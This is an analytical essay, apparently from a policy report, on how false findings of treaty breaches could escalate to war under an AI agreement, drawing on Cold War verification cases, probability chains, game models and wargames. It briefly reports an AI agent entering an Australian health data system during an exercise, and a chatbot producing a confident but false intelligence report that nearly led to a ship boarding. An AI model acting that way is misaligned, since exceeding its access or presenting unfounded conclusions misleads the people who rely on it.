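A false belief that a rival is cheating can also encourage a state to cheat. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Some who worked in the program said they had believed the Americans were doing the same.

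Moscow had some grounds for suspicion. The United States had run a large offensive program until Nixon's announcement, and it continued defensive research at Fort Detrick in Maryland, which outsiders could not easily distinguish from weapons work. In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that CIA officers had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order. American intelligence may also have planted some of the suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to convince Moscow that a secret American biological program was continuing. A better-documented operation in the 1960s passed Moscow misleading information about nerve gas, apparently so that Soviet scientists would waste time and money trying to match it.

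The belief was mistaken, as far as anyone has established. The CIA's toxin was enough for assassinations but not for a war, and no one has found a secret successor to the old program.

In the early 1970s the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that worked on biological weapons and employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Ken Alibek, one of its senior officials, wrote that he and his colleagues assumed Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons was a trick. He changed his mind 22 years later, in December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and saw that the old weapons buildings were derelict or had other uses. By his account, military colleagues still wanted the delegation to report that it had found a weapons program.

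In 1979 anthrax from the program escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet Union kept breaching the convention until it dissolved, and Western governments knew little about the program's scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Anyone who cites the program as a warning against false suspicion should also count it as one of the largest missed breaches in the history of arms control.

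The evidence that Soviet suspicion caused the program is weak. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and in the early 1970s its leading scientists were urging the government to catch up with the West in molecular biology. Alibek joined Biopreparat after the government had made its main decisions, and his superiors had an obvious reason to tell their staff that the enemy was cheating. The evidence that disinformation played a role is weaker still, because no public Soviet document shows that the planted reports influenced the leaders who approved the program. Suspicion more plausibly helped the program continue, because officials who believed the Americans were cheating saw no reason to stop.

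### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 forbade underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify it for many years, but both governments said they would respect the limit from 1976. American officials estimated the size of Soviet tests from distant seismic stations, and some tests appeared to exceed the limit.

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude, using a formula based on tests of known yield. For American analysts, most of those tests were in Nevada, which lies above hot rock that weakens seismic waves. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the waves much better. An explosion there therefore produces a stronger signal than an equal explosion in Nevada.

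A small difference in seismic magnitude makes a large difference to the estimated yield. Suppose magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, and the rock in Kazakhstan adds 0.35 compared with the rock in Nevada. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would overestimate the yield by a factor of about 2.9 (10^(0.35/0.75)), so a legal test of 150 kilotons would seem to be about 440. American agencies did correct for geology, but many seismologists thought they corrected too little. If the agencies allowed for only 0.2 of the 0.35, the same test would still seem to be about 240 kilotons.

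Even with the right formula, random error would have made some legal tests look like violations. Suppose a yield estimate has a 95% chance of being within a factor of two of the truth. A test of 120 kilotons then has about a 26% chance of appearing to exceed the 150-kiloton limit. Across ten such tests, the chance that at least one appears illegal is about 95%. A state that regularly tested just under the limit would almost certainly look guilty at some point, and so would a laboratory that kept its training runs just below a cap.

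In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely" violation. Its response was mild. It refused to seek ratification until the two sides agreed on better verification, but it kept American tests within the limit and did not abandon the treaty.

Lynn Sykes and other seismologists argued publicly that the Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. In 1986 the CIA changed its method, which lowered its estimates. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the pattern of Soviet tests fitted compliance with the limit.

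The two governments then tested each other's measurements in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk in September. Each team placed a cable in a hole close to the other side's device. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened gave an estimate of the yield that did not depend on how well distant rock carried seismic waves. The Americans could then compare the yield of a Soviet explosion with the seismic magnitude recorded at their own stations. The result supported the view that earlier American estimates had allowed too little for geology.

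One explosion could not establish the size of all the earlier ones, so the charge is doubtful rather than conclusively false. It probably helped delay the treaty, which entered into force only in December 1990, and it gave opponents of a complete test ban an argument that the Soviet Union could not be trusted. But nobody used force or resumed testing above the limit. Waiting was also fairly safe for the United States, because even if the Soviet Union had tested a few bombs above 150 kilotons, it would have gained little that American forces could not already deter.

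### The Kara Sea earthquake, 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a small event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia had its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the year before, although the treaty had not entered into force. Because American intelligence had also recently noticed activity at the site, some officials suspected a secret nuclear test, and the press reported their suspicion before the end of August.

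The first estimates of the event's location were rough. When seismologists added data from more stations, they placed it under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometers from the test site. They also found a smaller tremor that occurred a few hours after the first and looked like an aftershock. The activity on land was real but unrelated to the event.

Washington asked Russia for an explanation, and Russian officials replied that it was an earthquake. The CIA asked a panel of outside experts to review the evidence. In early November, less than three months after the episode began, the agency announced that the event had not been nuclear and was unrelated to the activity at the test site. By then, independent seismologists had already identified it as an earthquake.

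The false alarm mostly damaged confidence in verification. Opponents of the treaty could point out that American experts had taken weeks to agree on what had happened, and the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. But many senators had other objections, and the false alarm probably changed few votes. Supporters could reply that the system had worked, because seismologists outside the government had the data to correct the agencies. Nobody outside the government could have corrected them if the only evidence had been a secret satellite photograph.

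### The Chinese ship, 2026

A more recent error nearly led to a confrontation at sea. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN investigation published on 18 September, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

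According to Ynetnews's account of the investigation, the error began when a special operations analyst gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open-source material with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. The professional format may have made the error more dangerous, because military leaders are used to relying on reports in that format.

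Armed Americans were preparing to board a Chinese ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at a report about its cargo and found a mistake. They called off the boarding. According to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, the officials had gone back to the original data, which did not support the report's identification of the cargo.

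The public evidence for this account is limited. It depends on four anonymous sources, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify the ship's cargo or destination. CNN could not tell whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Three senior Democratic senators asked for investigations by inspectors general, but their letter is not a second source for the story. It cited public reports, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* points out that the material the senators released did not independently establish the failures. No outcome of any investigation seems to be public.

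One of CNN's sources said the report had almost started a war. That is possible, but Perfil rightly cautions that the public evidence does not show whether a boarding would have led to a clash. The crew might have let the Americans search the ship, and Beijing might have only protested. The known harm was small because officials checked in time. If the account is accurate, though, they came close to using force against a nuclear-armed country's ship on evidence that a closer look could refute.

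The same thing could easily happen under an AI agreement. An analyst might give a chatbot a list of chip purchases and electricity records and receive a confident but mistaken description of a secret training run. Ynetnews reports that officials told CNN American agencies use different AI tools under inconsistent standards and have no single set of rules for verifying the output.

### Iran, June 2025

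Iran was attacked after a breach finding, but its case is not a simple example of a finding leading to an attack. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors declared, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, which requires it to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors account for it. Inspectors had been asking for years about traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran had not credibly explained some of them. Iran also had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

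No one has shown that this finding was false. Iran rejected it as political, but the Board had documented grounds for its complaint. The Board had not found that Iran was building a bomb. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said a few days later that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make one. American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that they did not believe Iran was building one. Treating the safeguards finding as proof of a weapons program would have gone well beyond the evidence.

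Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, the day after the vote, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The vote may have made Israel's attack easier to justify, but Israel would quite possibly have gone ahead without it. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had first intended to attack in April 2025. The 60 days that President Trump had set for nuclear talks with Tehran had also run out.

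The twelve-day war killed more than 1,000 people in Iran, according to Iranian authorities, and around 30 in Israel. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. Some returned later, but in November the agency reported that it had been unable to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium for five months. Before the attacks, inspectors had known roughly how much of this uranium Iran had and where it was.

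The link between the attacks and the loss of access is clearer than the link between the finding and the attacks, because Iran's parliament passed the law suspending cooperation within days of the bombing. Iranian politicians were also angry with the IAEA and accused it of preparing the way for the attack. Iraq had drawn a similar conclusion about openness after Osirak, although it stayed inside the treaty. So even a well-founded breach finding can leave inspectors knowing less if an attack follows it.

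### What so few cases can show

These cases are too few and too unrepresentative to show how often false findings lead to disaster. Iraq is famous because the war did so much harm, and investigators could establish the error because the invasion let them search the country. A false finding that nobody corrected would appear in the record as a true one. When analysts suspect a breach and find an innocent explanation a day later, they usually leave no record for historians.

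Three of the six false or doubtful findings, those about the Soviet tests, the Kara Sea and the Chinese ship, did little damage. The true share of errors that do little damage is probably much higher than half, since harmless errors attract less attention. The seismic network that supports the test ban records tens of thousands of events a year, and analysts attribute nearly all of them to earthquakes and mine explosions without any government making an accusation.

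Existing hostility seems to have made damage more likely. American leaders already regarded Iraq as an enemy, and they were looking for ways to hit back at al-Qaeda when they chose al-Shifa as a target. Hostility alone was not enough to cause disaster, however. Relations between Washington and Moscow were very bad in 1984, but the accusation about nuclear tests led to several years of technical argument instead of an attack.

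Time to check the evidence also helped. Seismologists had years to study the Soviet tests and almost three months to explain the Kara Sea event. The United States struck al-Shifa thirteen days after the embassy bombings, without a second soil sample. But in Iraq, inspectors were already checking the claims and said how much longer they needed, and the governments that wanted war decided not to wait. Time helps only if leaders think they can safely wait. American leaders could in 1984, because a slightly larger Soviet test would not have changed the balance of power.

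All these comparisons are uncertain because the targets also differed in their ability to retaliate. Iraq and Sudan could not seriously hurt the United States, whereas the Soviet Union, Russia and China all had nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation may explain the restraint better than patience or good relations do, though it would do less to prevent covert sabotage or a race.

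## How likely is a false finding to end in catastrophe?

A false finding leads to a catastrophic war only if several other things also go wrong, and any of them might not happen. Multiplying their probabilities gives a rough idea of the risk, though nobody has measured them. *Catastrophe* here means at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, as *Against racing to AGI* defines it. The Iraq war falls far below that threshold, so a false finding could still lead to a terrible war even if catastrophe is unlikely.

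### Four steps to a catastrophic war

The route through sabotage or strikes has four steps. Someone makes a false finding, the accuser uses force because of it, the accused state retaliates, and the conflict becomes catastrophic. The table gives illustrative probabilities for one agreement over ten years. Each probability after the first assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Illustrative chance | Three times as high |
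|---|---|---|
| A false finding occurs | 10% | 30% |
| The accuser uses force | 10% | 30% |
| The victim retaliates | 30% | 90% |
| The conflict becomes catastrophic | 10% | 30% |
| All four happen | 0.03% | 2.4% |

The lower values give a chance of about 1 in 3,300. Tripling each value raises the chance to about 1 in 41, 81 times as high. A reasonable person could defend either set of values. In the repeated-game example, a false-alarm rate of 5% a year gave a 40% chance of a false alarm within a decade. But a careful secretariat would not turn every alarm into a finding.

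Uncertainty about the values also raises the average risk. Suppose each of the lower values is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, and the four errors are independent. The average chance of catastrophe is then about 0.23%, almost eight times the original estimate, because tripling a value adds more to the product than dividing it by three takes away. If the values are instead either all too high or all too low, the average rises to about 1.2%.

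The errors might well all be in the same direction, since one crisis could affect every step. Delaney notes that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan. Analysts would then also be quicker to suspect cheating, and diplomats would find it harder to stop the fighting. Much of the risk over ten years could therefore come from a few very tense weeks.

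Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a similar chain to study how smaller wars might draw in great powers. They multiply the rate of such wars by the chances that great powers get involved on opposing sides, that the fighting escalates and that efforts to calm it fail. They use the chain mainly to identify which steps matter most, and do not offer a precise estimate. A chain like this can also miss paths to catastrophe. The table, for example, omits the spiral in which the accused state attacks first.

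The race route has fewer steps. After a false finding, the agreement has to collapse, and the race that follows has to end in catastrophe. With illustrative chances of 10% for the finding, 30% for the collapse and 5% for the catastrophe, the combined chance is 0.15%, five times the lower estimate for the strike route. Governments would find it much easier to stop complying than to attack, and a race can become dangerous without anyone retaliating. But the 5% should include only the extra danger from racing, because AI might have caused a catastrophe under the agreement too. Experts' estimates of the danger from advanced AI range from almost nothing to near certainty, so this estimate is even less reliable than the one for war.

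### How often do states attack to stop a rival?

States have often feared a rival's new weapons without going to war over them. American officials discussed attacking the Soviet nuclear program in the late 1940s and China's in the early 1960s, and Soviet officials considered attacking China's in 1969. None of these attacks took place, even though the governments were right about what their rivals were building.

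Historians disagree about how many wars were preventive, because leaders usually have several motives. Germany's leaders went to war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing strength and partly to support an ally. Pre-emptive wars are easier to identify and seem to be very rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three among the 67 wars between states since 1816. One of the three was the First World War, so even a rare kind of war can do enormous harm.

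The nuclear programs that states have bombed, in Iraq, Syria and Iran, all belonged to countries without nuclear weapons. A 10% chance that the United States or China would bomb the other after a false finding therefore looks high. A 10% chance of sabotage looks more plausible. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel built Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. The record probably undercounts such operations, since the attacker tries to hide them and the victim may prefer not to admit them.

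### Would AGI make preventive war more likely?

Past restraint might be a poor guide if leaders believed that a rival's AI would leave them permanently helpless. Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that make preventive war more tempting in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and ask how developing AGI would change them. Another version of their work, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the framework to three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

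It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In that case, the country that already had AGI would attack a rival trying to catch up, whereas the usual picture is of a lagging country attacking the leader out of fear. One possible reason is that the leader would know from experience what AGI could do, while the laggard would have to guess. If the paper is right, a false finding by the leader may be especially dangerous, even though the leader has the least immediate cause for fear.

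The odds depend heavily on what leaders believe about AI. The same false finding could be much more dangerous if they take superintelligence seriously than if they regard AI as another useful industry. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes the dilemma this creates for people who advise governments in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his AI newsletter. Explaining how powerful AI might become could make leaders more willing to attack, but saying little would leave them unprepared. Clark thinks most people would immediately choose to inform them, but he does not find the case for it airtight.

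Two contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues differ on how much weight to give these beliefs. James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. A country that wanted to disarm its rival would have to find and destroy nearly all of its nuclear weapons at once, using a plan it could not test in realistic conditions. The rival could respond with decoys, unpredictable movements, computers cut off from outside networks, and other ways of delivering warheads. Fearon thinks that even a country with huge economic and military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If he is right, a country could survive losing the race, and its government could take the time to check a doubtful finding.

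Karl Mueller accepts that a disarming attack might be a technical fantasy but points out that leaders could still act on the fear of one. Fearon's argument makes force less likely only if officials know and believe it during a crisis. They might, since armed forces have spent decades planning how their nuclear weapons would survive an attack and have people whose job is to explain this. Officials would be harder to reassure about weapons that nobody has built yet.

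RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on past shifts in power and on nuclear proliferation, suggests that doubt about AGI could make preventive action especially tempting but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against an unclear danger. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, puts more emphasis on restraint. He thinks intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war. His argument is persuasive about what a cautious government would do, but the Iraq case showed that a government can also treat unreliable intelligence as solid.

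### Why both sides sabotage in one model

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, is less optimistic about restraint. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma that the United States and China play only once. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. (In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.)

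The following payoffs are illustrative and show how this can happen. They are one country's payoffs, and its rival faces the same choice:

| | Rival refrains | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 3 | 1 |
| Sabotage | 4 | 2 |

Sabotage adds 1 to a country's payoff whatever its rival does, so both countries choose it and receive 2, although each would receive 3 if neither did. This result holds only if a country gains more from slowing its rival than it loses by attacking, even when the rival has attacked nobody, and if the two countries can't make a binding promise. The game also has only one round, so neither country risks losing future cooperation.

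In this game, each country would sabotage its rival even if it were certain that the rival had complied. An agreement would therefore fail even without a false finding, so the model cannot show that false findings cause sabotage.

The danger of war changes the result. Suppose that any sabotage, by either side, brings a 5% chance of a conflict that lowers each country's payoff by 30, which is an expected loss of 1.5. A country that sabotages a peaceful rival now gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by refraining. If its rival is going to sabotage it anyway, it does better to respond in kind, since it gets 0.5 instead of −0.5. With these numbers, each country will refrain if it thinks the chance that its rival will sabotage it is below one in three. A false accusation can push its estimate above that threshold.

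Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come with an AGI breakthrough, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition less stable. Repeated play often helps rivals to cooperate, but it can have the opposite effect if an advantage in one round makes a country stronger in the next, because the country then has more reason to strike early. Conditions in which the two countries might cooperate to limit the spread of AGI appear only when Root includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that its makers cannot control.

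In RAND's earlier model, by Abraham and colleagues, neither country can attack the other, and both can hold back if racing is harmful enough. The two models give different starting results mainly because they assume different payoffs, and neither set comes from observing how governments behave. The models can help work out what would have to be true for sabotage to be attractive, but they provide little evidence of how often it would happen.

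### What players do in simulated crises

Some researchers have asked people to play the governments instead. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes lessons from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which players represent governments and AI companies trying to build radically transformative AI. There are usually four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The paper draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. An independent expert questioned the three lead facilitators about the patterns they had noticed.

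The facilitators report that races often divide the players into national blocs, with American companies siding with the United States and Chinese companies with China. The losing bloc then uses military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Before the final stage of the game, players use military force less often, and mostly over Taiwan. Cyberwarfare is common throughout, especially for espionage. Players frequently steal model weights (the files that contain a trained AI model) or secret algorithms.

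Players in the games do reach agreements, but these are fragile. Even when players have agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, they often deceive and find it hard to trust one another. Some of their suspicions are therefore correct, so the games support the concern about missed breaches as much as the concern about false findings. The facilitators say that running the games made them significantly more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

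*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a different set of exercises at RAND. A simulated National Security Advisor leads a discussion among participants, who have to respond to an AI development that is also an immediate crisis for the United States. Participants who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain a major advantage urged a more aggressive response. This fits the argument that beliefs about AI affect the chance of an attack, although people who already favored a tough policy may also have been more willing to believe in the advantage.

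Games like these can reveal moves planners had not considered, but they can't be used to estimate the probability of war. Intelligence Rising is meant partly to teach players about catastrophic risks, and a game in which everyone waited for inspectors would not serve that purpose well. Players also know that the game will end in a few hours and nobody will die. The facilitators found that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, which suggests that players might portray Chinese leaders poorly.

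Gruetzemacher and colleagues also rely on facilitators' memories and do not say in how many games the losing side attacked. Axios says such attacks happen sometimes, which is weaker than the paper's wording. Even an exact count would apply to race scenarios in general rather than to false findings. Researchers could study false findings by giving some groups accurate evidence of a breach and others misleading evidence, without telling them which they had, and comparing how often each attacked.

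### Would the victim retaliate, and would the fighting stop?

Whether a state retaliates depends on what it can do and whether it knows who attacked it. Iraq did not hit back after Israel bombed its nuclear reactor in 1981. Iran fired missiles at Israel when Israel attacked it in June 2025, but its response to the Stuxnet cyberattack was much milder. American officials blamed Iran for later cyberattacks on banks, and no war followed. If the United States or China bombed the other's data centers, the chance of retaliation would probably be well above 30%. It might be lower after covert sabotage.

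The kind of force that a government is least likely to use may therefore account for most of the danger. Suppose that a false finding has a 30% chance of leading to sabotage, that sabotage has a 20% chance of provoking retaliation, and that the resulting conflict has a 2% chance of becoming catastrophic. For a strike, the corresponding chances are 2%, 90% and 15%. If a false finding is 10% likely, the risk of catastrophe is about 0.012% from sabotage and 0.027% from strikes. In this example, strikes account for more than twice as much risk as sabotage, even though sabotage is fifteen times as likely.

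Nuclear-armed countries have fought each other directly without a catastrophe. China and the Soviet Union clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in 1999, 2019 and 2025. In 2019, Pakistan retaliated within about a day of an Indian airstrike, and the crisis still ended quickly. These four cases are encouraging but would be weak evidence even if they closely resembled a fight over AI. If each had carried a 30% chance of catastrophe, all four would still have ended safely about a quarter of the time.

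The superpowers may have avoided war with each other during the Cold War partly because of conditions that AI could weaken. Kempkey and colleagues note that none of their proxy conflicts became a great-power war, but attribute this to careful and sometimes barely successful management of a risk that stayed high. Leaders could communicate with each other, usually had hours to decide, and recognized each other's nuclear red lines. They could also blame some hostile acts on local allies who had gone further than their patrons wanted. If AI systems shorten the time for decisions or fill a crisis with convincing disinformation, the next conflict may be harder to manage. The researchers also acknowledge that AI might help governments manage a crisis.

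### Delaney's estimate

Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM would work in a scenario where the United States races toward superintelligence and China tries to stop it. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost completely powerless. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work as its supporters describe.

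By his reasoning, an attack depends on particular conditions. China is most likely to see the danger and have time to act if the transition takes between months and years, because it may not notice faster progress in time, and slower progress may never give the United States a decisive lead. China may also decide that it can stay close behind by copying or stealing American models, which would make an attack unnecessary. Influential people in China also seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will produce superintelligence.

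Delaney's numbers imply a 42% chance that China attacks effectively and a 17% chance that it does so without the United States backing down. Even in the second case, war might not follow, because the United States could keep racing in protected data centers without striking back. The 42% is far above the table's lower value of 10% for the use of force. Replacing the 10% with 42%, and leaving the other lower values unchanged, raises the total from 0.03% to about 0.13%.

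That substitution probably overstates the risk from a false finding. In Delaney's scenario, China can collect years of evidence of a real race, whereas a false finding might rest on one set of records and concern a run that threatened nobody. His estimate also includes cyberattacks, which he considers much more likely than missiles. A false finding could still lead to his scenario if the accuser came to believe that the accused was racing. He presents these figures as personal judgements, and a modest change in each would alter the result a lot. If all three were 50%, the chance that MAIM works would fall to 12.5%.

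### The risk of war without deterrence

A government that gave up on threats and concentrated on winning the race would still risk war. *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks that racing increases. The incentive to attack is particularly strong if a rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others, and racing makes such a promise harder to believe. A state could attack for this reason even without an agreement or a finding that someone had broken it. Frelinger and Mueller likewise regard an all-out race as a serious security risk in itself.

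This argument against racing starts from the racers' own premise that AGI would bring decisive power, which *Against racing to AGI* grants at first and questions only later. Someone who wants to race because the winner will dominate the world has to expect the losers to know this too. Someone who doubts that AGI would be so decisive has less reason to fear a war over it, but also much less reason to race.

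We therefore have to compare the chance of war after a false finding with the chance of war without an agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that an unrestrained race carries a 2% chance of a catastrophic war over a decade, and that an agreement reduces this to 0.5% if nobody makes a false finding. With the lower values in the table, false findings add 0.03 percentage points, so the agreement is still much safer than the race. The higher values add 2.4 points, which raises the total to about 2.9% and makes the agreement more dangerous than the race. The risk would be nearer the low end if parties responded to findings with inspections or suspensions rather than sabotage.

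Even a false finding that only ended the agreement could lead to war later. Each government would be racing against a rival it now distrusted, and the accuser would treat the finding as evidence of what its rival meant to do with AGI.

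## What could stop a wrong finding from escalating?

A false finding leads to war only if the accuser uses force before it discovers its mistake and the victim then hits back. Governments could make this less likely by asking about suspicious activity before accusing anyone, letting the accused clear itself, making AI projects harder to cripple, and agreeing on limits to sabotage. All of these safeguards have weaknesses, and the ones that rely on checking also take time, which a cheating state could use to finish its AI project.

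### Asking before accusing

In December 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission to handle questions about two arms agreements they had signed that May. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defenses, and an interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Delegations met in private in Geneva at least twice a year. One side could ask about something it had noticed, the other could explain, and the two could agree on how to read an unclear term, but the commission could not rule that either side had broken an agreement.

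In 1973 American intelligence noticed silos of an unfamiliar design under construction at Soviet missile sites. If the silos were for missiles, the Soviet Union was breaking the freeze. Soviet officials replied that the silos were protected launch-control posts, and the State Department told Congress in 1978 that further intelligence had confirmed this. Moscow also objected to the large shelters the United States was putting over its own silos while modernizing them, saying they blocked its satellites' view. American officials said the shelters kept the weather out, but in 1977 the United States cut the shelters' size by almost half.

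Because the talks were private, either government could drop a suspicion without retracting a public accusation. But privacy also made the commission easy to distrust. Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defense secretary, complained that it had become a place to bury Soviet violations. The commission handled the clearest violation poorly. In 1983, American intelligence discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a location the ABM Treaty did not allow. Soviet officials said it was for tracking satellites and did not admit the violation until 1989.

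The silo question was easier to settle than a similar question about AI would be, because the United States could check the Soviet answer from space. The answer alone was weak evidence, since a guilty state would probably have given the same one. A satellite can show that a data center exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or running a cloud service. A consultative commission for AI would therefore need other evidence to test the answers it received.

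### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have no such commission, and their first attempt at talks went badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland where the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

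The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to something more general: a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to both governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The announcements use different names for the technology, which the White House calls "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls AI. The two countries also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

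The governments have since said little about how the channel would work. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would have to be reported or what should happen after an alert. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November.

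The channel has a narrower purpose than the Cold War commission. Its published wording covers incidents, and neither government has promised to answer questions about a suspected breach. An alert could still prevent some false findings. Suppose again that a stray American agent alters the usage records of a Chinese computing cluster. If Washington reported the intrusion, inspectors would have an innocent explanation for the mismatched records before anyone suspected a hidden training run.

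However, Washington can only pass on what it knows. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first need domestic rules that make AI companies report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for telling each other about them. One of OpenAI's agents entered the Australian health data system during an exercise in June, but this did not become public until September. Officials may have known earlier, but an alert that took three months would come too late in a two-week crisis.

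The channel might also close when the two governments most need it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first dialogue took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations. A trade dispute could therefore easily disrupt later dialogues. Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips again on 16 November, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Political disputes have interrupted military talks before. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, regular meetings on safety at sea stopped in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not resume until April 2024.

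Those talks have since become routine again. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports a round that ended on 20 November and a meeting of a separate working group on crisis communication in Washington earlier that month. Officials who already know one another may find it easier to ask an awkward question, if their governments let them keep talking.

### Evidence that can clear the accused

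Under the reference agreement, the secretariat can ask for managed access when it sees signs of a breach in its records. The earlier illustration, in which 90 of the 585 alarms were correct and 495 were false, shows how much this might help. Suppose that 90% of the compliant sites grant access and satisfy the inspectors, and that 10% of the sites in breach manage to fool them. The chance of a breach is then about 2% at a site that passes and about 62% at a site that refuses or fails, compared with 15% before the inspection.

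This works only if innocent states are willing to let inspectors in, and Coe and Vaynman warn that an inspection can expose a state's vulnerabilities. To confirm that a cluster was not training a large model, an inspector might need to see how many chips it had, how they were connected and what they had been used for. A military planner would want much the same information, along with where the power and cooling came from. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. After that, even a government that was complying with an agreement might reasonably worry about who was inspecting it.

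Suppose such worries lead only half of the compliant sites to open up and pass. The chance of a breach at a site that refuses or fails then falls from 62% to about 25%. Refusal is much weaker evidence of guilt when many innocent states also refuse. An accuser that overlooked this would make more false findings, especially against the states most worried about an attack.

An inspection can satisfy both sides only if it gives the accuser enough access to be reassured without requiring more than the accused can safely allow. Engineers might be able to reduce the access required. Daley describes computing hardware that could prove cryptographically how it had been used without revealing the details of the training. Inspectors could then confirm that a training run had stayed below the limit without reading the developer's code.

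Better technology will not necessarily close the gap between the access the accuser needs and the access the accused can allow. Daley points out that improved AI analysis would help inspectors detect violations, but would also help them infer secrets from whatever they saw. So although the accuser would need less access, the accused could also allow less. Domestic opponents of the agreement could cite any remaining doubt to demand more intrusive inspections.

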